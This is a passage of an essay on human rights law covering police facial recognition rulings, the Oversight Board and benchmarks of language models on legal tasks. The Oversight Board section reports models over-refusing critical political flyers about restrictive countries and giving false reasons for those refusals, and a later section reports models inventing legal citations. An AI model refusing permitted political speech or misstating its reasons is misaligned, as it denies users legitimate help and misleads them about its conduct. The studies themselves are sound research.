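| Who may go on the watchlist? | Several clear categories, plus anyone about whom the police want intelligence | Listed categories that depend on the purpose. At a crime hotspot, they include people suspected of the main types of offence committed there. |
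| Where may the cameras go? | No criteria | At the hotspot, event or site, or close to it. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where crime, or the rise in crime, is in the top quarter for the local police district. |

A senior officer must also approve each use in writing and must refuse if the police could achieve the same aim in a less intrusive way.

The claimants argued that these limits had little effect in practice. Their expert, a professor of operational research, estimated that the police could put cameras in 85% of London, counting crime hotspots and the routes into them. He later reduced this to 62% by counting only roads and paths. The police replied that hotspots covered 25% of the city and that cameras could physically go in only 7.6% of it. Holgate and Farbey refused to admit the expert's reports because the share of London covered would not have affected the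 legal question. In their view, the size of the area a policy covers does not determine whether it has clear rules or leaves everything to an officer's whim.

The claimants also objected, more persuasively, that the police could put a burglar from south-west London on a watchlist in the north-east. The police's lawyer conceded that people in three of the five categories for crime hotspots, including those wanted by the courts, need not have any link to the location. For those categories, the judges relied on the policy's limits on the purpose of each use and on the officer's duty to check that the use is proportionate.

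The claimants thought that this duty merely restated the law. The judges disagreed because the policy gives practical guidance, such as treating clinics, schools and places of worship as sensitive, which is more than South Wales offered. But at the last step an officer must still strike a "fair balance", the kind of open judgement that Koskenniemi criticises, so one of the main protections against broad discretion still leaves the officer with rather broad discretion.

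### What the London judges were not asked

The claimants neither argued that London's use of the cameras was disproportionate nor invoked the equality duty on which Bridges had won. The judges considered the risk of racial discrimination "no more than faintly asserted". The police said, unchallenged, that a 2023 National Physical Laboratory study had found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender. Page (2026) writes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the challenge's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

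London's police scanned about 1.7 million faces in 130 operations between September 2024 and May 2025, using watchlists that averaged more than 15,000 names. South Wales had used lists of 400 to 800. The much larger London programme passed because the test concerns how clear the rules are, not how many people they affect. The number of people affected could matter to proportionality, but the Court of Appeal had given it little weight in Bridges. The London policy's guidance to officers gives it more weight, treating a use as less likely to be proportionate if it affects more people.

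The police have meanwhile started mounting cameras on structures such as lampposts. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), these cameras scanned more than 470,000 people and led to 173 arrests during a six-month trial in Croydon, and the force plans to use them in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Holgate and Farbey had declined to consider what permanent cameras might lead to, calling it speculation. Big Brother Watch said after the judgment that Thompson was seeking to appeal, but there appears to be no appeal ruling yet.

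### Glukhin and the cardboard protester

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing prosecution for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on Telegram and identified him within two days. A week after the protest they arrested him at an underground station, and he said officers told him the facial recognition cameras had found him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for not notifying the authorities of a demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

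In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the applicant could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had used it, since the government had not denied it or explained how else the police had identified him so quickly. The lack of a record therefore counted against the state, which gives governments a reason to keep records.

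The European Court had "strong doubts" that Russian law was clear enough, because the law allowed the use of biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice" without limiting the situations, the purposes or the people police could target. But the Court decided the case on whether the surveillance was necessary. Glukhin had protested alone and peacefully and had committed only a minor offence. Using facial recognition to find him served no "pressing social need" and could discourage others from protesting. The Court unanimously found violations of his rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him 9,800 euros in damages.

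The Court did not decide whether facial recognition is acceptable in general. It quoted a 2020 recommendation by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights that states should never use the technology to identify peaceful protesters, but it did not adopt this as a rule.

In *Glukhin*, the European Court of Human Rights held that live facial recognition needs "the highest level of justification", which does not fit easily with the British cases. The Court of Appeal placed the technology somewhere between keeping photographs and keeping DNA samples. Holgate and Farbey saw no reason to change that, and their judgment does not cite *Glukhin*. The classification matters because British courts require more precise rules for more intrusive measures.

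The facts may explain much of the difference. Moscow's police used the cameras to track down one man because of a protest and kept images of him, while London's system deletes almost everyone's data immediately. But the European Court requires the highest level of justification for live facial recognition generally, so Thompson's lawyers would have a reasonable argument on appeal.

### How definite are the requirements?

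Six requirements recur in these rulings.

| Requirement | Main rulings | How definite is it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clear legal basis | Bridges, Thompson and Carlo | Fairly definite. The rules must be public and understandable, but a police policy can be enough. |
| Limits on officials' discretion | Bridges, Thompson and Carlo, Glukhin | Definite about what the rules must cover, such as who and where. Much less definite about how narrow they must be. |
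| A way to inspect the system | SyRI, the Greek subsidy case | Definite in Greece, where the authorities must explain the main steps and the facts used. Loose in SyRI. |
| Checks for bias | Bridges, the student-grant case | Definite that British police must investigate the risk. No ruling sets a figure for how large a difference between groups is too large. |
| Safeguards for data | Bridges, Glukhin | Definite about deleting the data of people who do not match. Otherwise mostly a list of subjects the rules should cover, such as storage and access. |
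| A sufficient need | Glukhin, the Marseille case | Clear in easy cases, such as a peaceful protester or a school that could use badges. Unclear for most ordinary crime. |

The rulings are clearest about procedure. They require public bodies to publish their rules, explain their decisions and test for bias, but leave it less clear how much surveillance those bodies may carry out once they have done so. The French and Swiss rulings in the Council of Europe's table fit this pattern. In 2022 France's highest administrative court upheld facial recognition in a police records database because it was strictly necessary for criminal investigations. In 2024 Switzerland's highest court struck down a Lucerne law on the mass capture of number plates and pictures of passengers, partly because the limits on collecting and keeping the data were too vague.

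These cases are still some of the best evidence against the charge that rights language is too vague to decide cases. Judges started from the word "private" in Article 8 and reasoned that a person's face is part of private life even in the street, that extracting its measurements interferes with private life, and that the police therefore need published rules on whom they look for and where. This reasoning was specific enough for London's police to write a policy that a court could check section by section.

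However, the judges relied not only on the word "private" but also on about forty years of rulings on telephone taps, police searches and DNA. Some of the requirements on bias came from equality legislation. The police set the exact figures in London's policy, such as the top quarter for crime and the 300 metres, just as a public authority set South Africa's 25 litres of water. Holgate and Farbey accepted the top quarter as a policy choice that nobody had challenged, and might well have accepted the top tenth.

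### A council's fraud model and a stranger's photograph

Suppose a city council asks an AI agent to build a model that chooses which housing benefit claims to investigate. The agent could use the rulings to plan its work. It would ask which law authorises the project, write down the permitted purposes and data, and record the factors behind each selection so that officials can explain it. It would also compare how often the model selects people from different groups, and delete data the council no longer needs. If the model selected one ethnic group twice as often as another, the student-grant ruling would be a strong reason to stop and look for a justification. That ruling does not settle whether a 10% difference would be acceptable, so the council and its lawyers would have to decide.

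The rulings show why identifying a face is a serious matter, but they bind public bodies that use facial recognition. They don't bind a user who uploads a photograph of a stranger on a train and asks an assistant for the person's name, or the assistant itself. Private companies mostly face data protection law instead. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, is contesting a fine from Britain's data protection regulator, arguing that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The assistant's developer could adopt the European Court's concern for the person in the picture and have the assistant refuse, but this would be the developer's own policy, because none of these courts has ruled on what an assistant may tell a user about a face.

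## From state duties to an assistant's choices: the Oversight Board

Human rights courts review what a state did to a person, usually years later and after hearing from both. When the European Court ruled in 2023 on Nikolay Glukhin's arrest, almost four years had passed since his protest. An AI assistant asked for a protest leaflet has to decide whether to help in seconds, before the leaflet exists, and with only the information the user has provided. If it refuses, nobody is imprisoned or fined, and the user can still write the leaflet or ask another assistant.

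A ruling that protects speech from punishment, such as the leaflet mocking a preacher, does not oblige an assistant to help write it. The courts' tests also depend on evidence from both sides, but no opposing lawyer questions what a user tells an assistant, and the people the leaflet attacks are not in the conversation.

A refusal is mild, so a developer needs less justification for one than a state needs for a prison sentence. But this holds only while users can go elsewhere, which may be hard because one model can run inside many products and several popular models may refuse the same requests.

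No court has worked through these differences for AI assistants. The closest experiment is Meta's Oversight Board, which has spent six years applying human rights law written for states to a company's decisions about posts.

### Kaye's proposal and the Board's set-up

David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, made the fullest early case that platforms should use human rights law. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, Kaye (2018) complained that companies moderated posts under their own vague rules, and thought national laws unsuitable for companies with users worldwide. He wanted companies to write human rights principles into their terms of service and follow "the same standards of legality, necessity and legitimacy that bind State regulation". Douek (2018) described Kaye's report as the first UN report on the regulation of users' posts.

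Kaye relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid harming people's rights and repair the harm they do. He conceded the Principles are not binding, but thought the companies' enormous role in public life was a strong reason to adopt them. He also expected companies to benefit, because a platform that follows human rights standards can more credibly hold governments to them.

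In the same report, he objected to laws that make platforms judge what is illegal, because their procedures may be unfair and their motives are mainly economic. This objection applies at least as strongly to an assistant that judges a request in private and in seconds.

Facebook, now Meta, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020, according to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. The Board has 20 members. Users can appeal to it when Meta removes their post or leaves up a post they reported, and Meta can refer cases itself. A panel of five members decides each case, and a majority of the full Board must approve the decision. Meta must follow the decision on the post but only has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations. Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust with separate trustees.

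The Board's remit has grown. In June 2026 it published its first decision on a disabled account. It agreed with Meta's permanent ban but, as SMEX reports, focused mostly on clear rules, fair procedure and appeals.

### The three-part test for a company

The Oversight Board's *Reasonable, Proportionate and Effective?* (2025), a paper on European platform regulation, explains how the Board adapts each part of the three-part test.

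| Part of the test | What a state must show | What the Board asks of a company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set by law | A public, precise law that limits officials' discretion | Published rules that let users know with reasonable certainty what they may post, and internal guidance that reviewers can apply consistently |
| Permitted aim | One of the aims listed in Article 19 of the ICCPR | An aim consistent with that list. The Board also considers restrictions that serve the purpose of the particular service. |
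| Necessary and proportionate | The least intrusive measure that works, at a cost to expression that the aim justifies | The same, so the company should not remove a post if showing it to fewer people would be enough |

The first and last parts apply fairly well even to an assistant. A developer can publish its rules, and the assistant can try milder steps than refusing, such as asking a question, adding a warning or writing part of what the user wants.

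The legitimate-aim requirement changes most when the test is applied to companies instead of states. Few people would object if a recipe website deleted political posts for being off topic, but keeping to the topic is not one of the aims listed in Article 19. If the purpose of the service counts as a legitimate aim, the requirement excludes very little, because the company decides what its service is for.

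### A video of somebody's friend

In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's automated system flagged it the next day and two users then reported it, but no human reviewed it. One of those two users appealed to the Board, saying that the video was AI-generated and that it impersonated a friend, who had not agreed to it and had already closed her account.

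Once the Board took the case, Meta's specialists reviewed the video and left it up for adults only. Meta's rule on intimate images has three conditions: the image is non-commercial and from a private setting, the person is nearly nude or in a sexual pose, and something signals a lack of consent. Meta agreed that the video would have broken the rule if the woman had reported it herself. Without her report, Meta had no sign that she was a real person. It does not generally accept reports from friends, because it cannot check them and might remove images that consenting adults chose to share.

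In June 2026 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*. The Board held that AI-generated impersonation is "non-consensual by default", so the video met all three conditions. It then asked whether removal would also pass the three-part test.

On clarity, the Board criticised Meta's wording, especially a separate ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop". Almost two years earlier, it had asked Meta to replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and "photoshop" with a broader term, and Meta had done neither. On the aim, it found that removal protects the rights of others, here the woman's rights to privacy, health and freedom from discrimination, since nearly all such images show women or girls. On necessity, it found that Meta had to remove the video because two milder measures would not be enough. A label would not help, because sharing and watching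 the video causes harm even when viewers don't believe it. An age limit would let the video keep circulating.

The Board also recommended that Meta treat AI-generated sexualised impersonation as a sign that the person depicted did not consent, let users name trusted friends who can report for them, and add a separate category to its reporting forms. The Board rejected scanning posts for users' faces because facial recognition creates its own privacy problems.

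The result seems right, but a court might have found the first step harder. Meta's own specialists had thought the rule allowed the video, so the person who posted it could not have been sure it was banned. When a criminal law is that unclear, the accused normally gets the benefit of the doubt. The Board could be less strict because the poster was only losing a video, much as it could leave Donald Trump's intent unresolved when it reviewed his suspension.

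The Board also had less evidence than most trial courts do. Its decision records statements from the friend and from Meta, but none from the poster or the woman. The Board relied on the friend for the central facts, that the woman was real and had not consented. Like an assistant, the Board therefore had to act on one person's account, though it had months to question Meta and consult experts.

The decision is a useful analogy for image generators. If a user uploads a photograph of a woman and asks for a video of her in lingerie, the assistant can assume that she has not agreed. The case for refusing the request is stronger than the case for removing a post, because refusal prevents harm that removal comes too late to undo. Refusal would also deny the video to a couple who both wanted it, but the Board has accepted this drawback for posts.

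### Ten models and forty political targets

The Oversight Board is now studying AI systems as well as posts. Meta plans to use a system built on language models to enforce its content rules, and the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research that will draw on confidential access to the system.

In July 2026 the Oversight Board published its first test of what models themselves will write. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares requests about five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with requests about five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The requests about each place had four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government in general.

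Two of the seven prompts asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), and three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support the target. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence and a limerick depicting or endorsing it. In March 2026 the researchers put every combination to ten models five times, in English and from an Australian internet address, yielding 13,524 answers. Automated classifiers sorted these into refusals and compliance, and matched human reviewers' decisions 97% of the time. A flyer that praised its target counted as a refusal.

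The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After the researchers adjusted for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times higher for restrictive places. This estimate is rough because there were only ten places (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 27). Refusal rates for the other requests hardly differed, at 41% in both groups for opinions, and 94% and 92% for violent material.

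The averages hide large differences between models. The study's text gives refusal rates for eight of them on flyers and limericks:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

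Some models gave false explanations for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's President Erdoğan. It said it makes no such flyers about any political figure, "regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers the researchers requested against President Trump. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king. The Board warns that such explanations are poor evidence of why a model refused.

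Local law cannot fully explain the refusals. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdoğan, although Turkey punishes people for insulting its president. The models may have learned that particular subjects, such as China or Asian monarchies, are sensitive without learning much about the law.

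The Board worries that models extend repressive laws to free countries, so that demonstrators in Brisbane might get less help with a flyer about China. This concern goes somewhat beyond the Board's tests. The flyer prompt opened by placing a protest in the country concerned, and nothing in its text indicated that the request came from Australia. A reasonable reading was that someone would hand out a flyer about Thailand in Bangkok and risk arrest. Most models refused the limerick prompt, which did not mention a protest, less often than the flyer prompt.

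The Board used Article 19 and General comment No. 34 as its rights standard and concluded that laws penalising criticism of the authorities are incompatible with the ICCPR. The general comment is slightly more cautious and expresses "concern" about laws against insulting monarchs. For the companies, the Board cited the Guiding Principles, under which a business should honour human rights as far as it can when local law conflicts with them.

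The Board did not apply the three-part test to the refusals themselves, so the study has no standard for how many refusals are too many. GPT-5.2 does well in the comparison because it refused about a quarter of requests everywhere, while Llama 4 Maverick looks worse even though it refused fewer overall. Human rights law clearly supports the Board's objection to copying repressive laws, but it is much less clear whether an assistant would be wrong to decline all requests for political flyers.

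The study's recommendations are reasonable whatever the right number of refusals is. The Board wants developers to publish how they respond to government demands, and to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer.

### Objections to the borrowed test

The most obvious objection is that a company does not make law or pursue public aims. Meta can rewrite its rules without a vote, and it wants to make money. A company may also be free to refuse speech where a state would not be. A newspaper that rejects a column does not violate the columnist's rights, and a developer could argue that it has the same right to choose what its assistant writes.

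The Oversight Board concedes that human rights law applies primarily to states. It replies that Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok have publicly committed to the Guiding Principles and that, as the special rapporteur later put it, their impact requires them "to assess the same kind of questions" as governments. This is a good answer for a company that has made the commitment and controls a large share of public debate, but it is weaker for a small developer with many competitors.

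Critics can also object that the test permits almost any result, as Koskenniemi complains of balancing. Meta could have defended its age limit as proportionate by pointing to consenting adults whose images it would otherwise remove by mistake. The Board decided that the harm to women mattered more, but it had no figures for how often each kind of mistake happens.

Kaye answers that companies should publish data and real examples so that outsiders can see how they apply the rules. The Board recommends checking proportionality twice, once for the policy as a whole and again on a sample of individual cases. Neither method settles how much weight each interest deserves, but both make a company's choices easier to predict and criticise. The test also excludes some options. For example, the Board gave a specific reason why labelling the video would not have satisfied it.

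A third worry is that legal language gives private decisions unearned authority. *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (Su, 2022) discusses the danger that companies will mistake good scores on human rights indicators for compliance and end up regulating themselves. The Board invites comparison with courts by calling its decisions "jurisprudence". Yet Meta has ignored some of the Board's recommendations for years, and the other developers in the July study never agreed to its authority. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) describes the Board as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta.

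In its defence, the Board can point to its separate trustees and some results. For example, Meta began telling users in 2024 when it had removed a post because of a government request. Su still sees a place for human rights law, partly because it supplies established meanings for disputed words such as "equality", but advises modest expectations.

### A flyer about a king

Suppose a user in Brisbane asks an assistant for a flyer criticising the King of Thailand. Human rights jurisprudence is fairly definite about what states may do in such cases. General comment No. 34 says that heads of state are legitimately open to criticism, and the Board has applied the same principle by analogy to posts on Meta's platforms. Thai law is therefore a poor reason to refuse this user.

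For a user in Bangkok, the same flyer could lead to years in prison. An assistant should warn the user before helping. No ruling establishes whether it must then write the flyer, or how much legal risk its developer has to accept in Thailand. Social media companies sometimes block a post only in the country that bans it, and a developer could limit a refusal in the same way.

### A stranger's address

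Suppose a user gives a woman's full name and asks where she lives. Human rights law protects her privacy, but most privacy rulings concern what the state may collect or publish.

The closest analogy is a 2014 ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice that Google may have to remove links from the results for a person's name, even if the linked pages are lawful, unless the public has a strong enough interest in finding them. The case concerned a private company answering a query about a named person, but that person had complained, and Google had time to consider the request. Kaye cites the ruling as an example of the private judging that worried him.

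In a recent Oversight Board case, a Russian activist tore up his passport at a press event, and a post showed his personal details. Meta's *Passport Biodata Shown in News Reporting* explains that the company referred the case because privacy and free expression conflicted. The Board recommended an exception for people who reveal their own details as a political act. By the same reasoning, an assistant could help a user design a protest poster showing the user's own passport.

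Neither case helps an assistant tell an old friend from a violent former husband, because the two people would type the same question. The case law gives no guidance on this point, so the developer has to choose a rule. Withholding a private person's home address is safer, since a friend usually has other ways to get in touch and a woman with a violent former husband may have no other protection.

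### A teenager's medical question

A fifteen-year-old asks whether emergency contraception will still work two days after sex, and adds that her parents must not find out.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child told states in 2009 to ensure that children can get confidential medical advice without a parent's consent when their safety or well-being requires it. In 1985 the House of Lords held that an English doctor could give contraceptive advice to a girl under sixteen who understood it well enough. Both are good analogies and support answering. But an assistant cannot judge a child's maturity in person, as a doctor can, or even be sure of the child's age.

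The Oversight Board's *Governing Chatbots for 13* (2026) announces a white paper with guidance on chatbots for 13- to 17-year-olds, and notes that children's rights to information, health, privacy and protection can conflict. Public comments closed on 2 June. At the end of October the Board still listed the paper as upcoming, and it does not appear to have come out since.

The UN human rights office has advised that limits on children's access to online services should target clearly identified harms, according to Digital Watch's *UN Human Rights Office issues guidelines on child safety online*. A blanket ban on sexual subjects would fit that advice badly. David Greene reports on Techdirt that Meta has struggled to restrict "age inappropriate" posts without also hiding information about reproductive health.

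The assistant should answer the girl's question promptly, because delay makes the pills less effective, and tell her where she can see a pharmacist or doctor. Deciding what to promise her about her parents is harder. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that parents can now see the topics their children ask Meta's assistant about, though not the conversations. The topic alone might reveal what this girl wants to hide. No human rights ruling appears to settle whether a company may show parents the topic, so the assistant should at least warn her that they might see it before she writes more.

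## How well language models handle human rights law

Suppose a woman posts photocopied articles to her brother in a Turkish prison, and the prison withholds them. She asks an AI assistant whether this violates his rights. The assistant first has to recall the right source, here Article 10 of the European Convention, which protects receiving information as well as expressing opinions. It has to cite Article 10 and any rulings correctly, then apply the three-part test to what the prison did. If she is thinking of going to court, she will also want the assistant to predict how the judges would rule.

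Recall, application, prediction and citation of human rights law are separate abilities, and a model can have one without the others. Researchers have tested the first three, mostly with small samples, but have paid less attention to citation. *UDHRBench* tests a model's own attitude to rights, which is separate from all four. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* that models accept limits on rights more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English.

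Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the best current ones may do better.

### Choosing and ranking rules on water

In the May 2026 pilot of their benchmark, HumRightsBench, Thais and colleagues gave four models fictional situations about the right to water. In one, the people of a poor settlement called Aqualess Heights depend on a few communal taps, which are often dry, and on private wells where unsafe water costs several days' wages. Each set of questions covers one part of the situation, such as women and children walking for hours to contaminated sources, or the government funding industrial projects instead of the settlement's pipes.

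The models had to identify the main failure or breach, pick the applicable rule from a list, put several rules in order, and propose remedies. Every model answered each question five times.

| Task | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Flash preview (December 2025) | Qwen 3.5-9B (February 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the issue, first question | 52.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% | 39.4% |
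| Identify the issue, second question | 67.5% | 59.5% | 71.0% | 51.9% |
| Pick the rule | 71.5% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 49.4% |
| Rank the rules | 22.5% | 18.0% | 24.0% | 2.5% |
| Propose remedies | 55.0% | 52.0% | 63.0% | 53.1% |
| Overall | 53.7% | 50.8% | 57.7% | 33.9% |

The three large models picked the right rule more than 70% of the time. This task is the nearest thing to a test of recall, but recognising "ICESCR Article 11" in a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

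The ranking scores look very low, partly because the marking was strict. The researchers compared each model's ranking with the answer key using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of rules in the same order as the key minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. A ranking passed if tau was at least 0.7. Five rules make ten pairs, so one reversed pair gives 0.8, which passes, and two give 0.6, which fails. A random ordering would pass about 4% of the time with five rules and about 1.5% with seven. The large models were well above chance, but the small Qwen model was not.

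The answer key is also debatable. It ranks binding treaties above non-binding interpretations, but the models had to consider relevance as well as authority, and the two can conflict. For the woman whose water company is about to cut her off, General Comment No. 15 is more relevant than the treaty article it interprets, which does not mention water. A model that ranked the comment first would lose marks for a reasonable answer. Thais and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking task goes only slightly beyond recall. The human rights experts who reviewed the questions gave a passing grade to 63% of the ranking questions, compared with 91% of those about picking a rule.

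Thais and colleagues worry most about the questions on identifying the issue, because a mistake there carries over into everything that follows. But their reviewers pointed out that some situations involve several failures at once, so the models had to choose the one that was "most" present, and lawyers might disagree about that too.

The remedy scores are very weak evidence of how well the models propose remedies. Software compared the meaning of each model's proposals with a reference list, and the researchers set the pass mark using two people's ratings of 40 answers. Those two people barely agreed beyond chance on which answers were good enough (a kappa of 0.02), so the software had no reliable human standard to match. Qwen, a model small enough to run on a single chip, slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.7 on remedies, which probably reflects a problem with the scoring more than Qwen's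 ability.

The pilot also covers only one right, and three of its scenarios have no expert ratings because reviewers dropped out. It supports the modest conclusion that large models from 2025 and early 2026 could usually match a water problem to the correct treaty article when choosing from a list.

### Citations that do not exist

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how often models invent or misreport human rights rulings and general comments. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of law.

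*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which concerns American legal briefs, separates several kinds of citation error, all of which could also occur in citations of human rights law. For example, an assistant that should cite *S.A.S. v. France*, the European Court's ruling on the face-veil ban, could invent a judgment instead. It could name the real judgment but point to the wrong paragraph, or quote words the judges never wrote. It could also cite the judgment for the claim that public safety justified the ban, which the Court rejected. A user who looks up the case will quickly discover that a judgment was invented, but has to read a real judgment to notice that it doesn't support the claim.

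According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), commercial legal research tools gave false information for 17% to 33% of queries in one evaluation, even though they retrieved documents and some vendors had advertised them as free of such errors. In another evaluation, general-purpose models gave false information at least 58% of the time. Those figures are for tools and models from 2024 or earlier, but the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024.

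One public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving false AI output, 1,264 of them from 2026. The total also rises when more lawyers use AI and more judges check for false output, so it is not an error rate.

Models may well do better on famous European judgments, which thousands of web pages discuss, than on UN decisions. The Human Rights Committee's decision on Sonia Yaker's niqab, for example, has the document number CCPR/C/123/D/2747/2016, and one wrong digit could lead a reader to a different case or to nothing. Researchers could test this by asking models about real and invented rulings from each body and checking every reference. McLaren and Rowe (2025) did something similar with general legal research in *You're right to be skeptical!*, giving made-up case citations to widely available AI tools.

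Models cite more reliably when they are given the document. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen gave GPT-5.4 the numbered facts of European Court cases (*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, 2026). The model never cited a paragraph number that didn't exist, but it cited too many paragraphs, about 21 per case compared with the Court's average of about 13.

### Looking up the rulings

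A developer can make an assistant less likely to invent rulings by having it search case law before it answers. *How this case-law search works* (2026) describes a tool that covers 19,822 European Court of Human Rights judgments in English. The tool searches by meaning as well as wording, so someone who asks whether the police can read their texts will find the rulings on intercepted communications.

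The tool's maker tested it against the European Court's own guides to its case law, which cite particular paragraphs for about 8,400 legal statements. The right case was among the first ten results about 86% of the time, and the exact paragraph about 70% of the time. This is useful, but an assistant that relied on the first ten results would miss the right case for about one statement in seven. The tool also favours leading cases. If the guides do too, it may do worse than it did in this test when the judgment that best fits a user's facts is obscure. Its maker warns that a relevant ruling may no longer be current law, as happened with the 2019 asylum rule at the Belarus border.

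No similar test appears to exist for the UN committees' decisions and general comments.

Finding the right text doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) had seven models (counting GPT-5 twice, because it ran at both low and high effort) predict the outcome of 13 European Court cases on freedom of assembly. The models received the short summary of facts that the Court circulates before it decides, so the ruling could not have influenced the wording. In one version of the test, the models received only this summary. In another, search software added relevant passages from the Court's guide to the subject. In the most elaborate version, GPT-5 combined such passages with a map of the legal concepts to outline the questions and precedents that mattered in each case.

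| Model | Summary only | With passages from the guide | With GPT-5's outline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 100% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 77% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 85% | 54% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38% | 46% | 85% |

With only 13 cases, each case accounts for almost eight percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. But GPT-5 at high effort scored about 31 points lower when given the passages, while GPT-4o, an older model, got every case right with them. Engel and colleagues suggest that retrieved text makes up for weak reasoning, but helps less when the reasoning is already strong and can then make the conclusion less accurate.

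The near-perfect results in the last column should be read with some caution. Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had training data that ended before all 13 rulings, so the other models' training data may have included some outcomes. GPT-5, one of those other models, wrote the outlines for every model. The outlines were not supposed to contain predictions, but choosing which question is decisive can reveal the answer. Anyone repeating the test should also check that the guide, a 2025 edition, does not already discuss the judgments to be predicted.

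Other language models graded the models' reasoning and also rated their use of precedent much higher with retrieval. Without documents, the models could state the general principles but could not supply specific references. However, the graders gave higher scores for precise references, which can still be wrong. Raina and colleagues give another reason to be careful with such grades. When three language models assessed GPT-5.4's legal reasoning, their scores were closer to each other than those of three law students were, but each model's scores matched the students' only weakly.

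### Applying the test to free expression

Raina and colleagues' main experiment is the best available test of whether a model can apply human rights law to facts. GPT-5.4 analysed 22 free-expression cases that the European Court published from April 2025 onwards. The model had to decide whether the state had interfered with expression and then apply each step of the three-part test.

The researchers gave the model the facts and national law as set out in the judgment, along with the 10 to 15 case-law references the Court had used, and asked it to put each reference where it belonged, so the model did not have to find the relevant rulings itself. The list may also have helped the model with the analysis by showing which earlier cases the judges had thought worth citing.

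The researchers tried three kinds of instructions. In the first, they asked only for an assessment and a decision. In the second, they included a legal expert's step-by-step description of how to reason. In the third, they had the model work out the steps itself from the Court's guide to Article 10. The law students then compared the answers with the Court's reasoning and rated how thoroughly the model had carried out each step.

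Even without guidance, GPT-5.4 included 96% of the test's expected steps, and the one it missed most often was lawfulness. The expert's instructions raised its average score for thoroughness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, and the guide raised it to 4.22. The three students' individual scores often differed by a point, but all three ranked the expert's instructions first, the guide second and the simple request last.

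The model made several recurring errors. It was often vague where the Court was firm, and it relied too much on national courts' findings, including some that a higher court had overturned. Its proportionality analysis was shallow and missed practical considerations that the judges found important. It also leaned towards finding a violation.

*Tergek v. Türkiye*, one of the 22 cases, concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner and resembles the woman's question about her brother. With the expert's instructions, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the interference was unlawful, then moved on to the next step. If it made that finding, it should have stopped there and concluded that there was a violation. The model also gave weight to a lower Turkish court's ruling that the interference was unlawful, even though Türkiye's Constitutional Court had disagreed.

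Missing information partly explains the model's error. The European Court accepted that the interference was lawful because neither side disputed it, but the model's input did not include the two sides' arguments.

GPT-5.4's poor result on proportionality is harder to excuse. The Court accepted that people could hide messages in large bundles of photocopies and that prison staff could not reasonably check every page. GPT-5.4 identified the need to weigh expression against security, but its answer did not address how the photocopies would affect the people running the prison. The students gave it 2 out of 5 for this step, with or without the expert's instructions.

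### Predicting violations

Researchers were using computers to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights years before today's chatbots. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained a fairly simple program on the words in 584 judgments, half of which had found a violation, and it predicted 79% of the outcomes correctly. In 2019 Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues applied neural networks to a much larger collection. Both projects used text from published judgments, which the Court writes after it has reached a decision.

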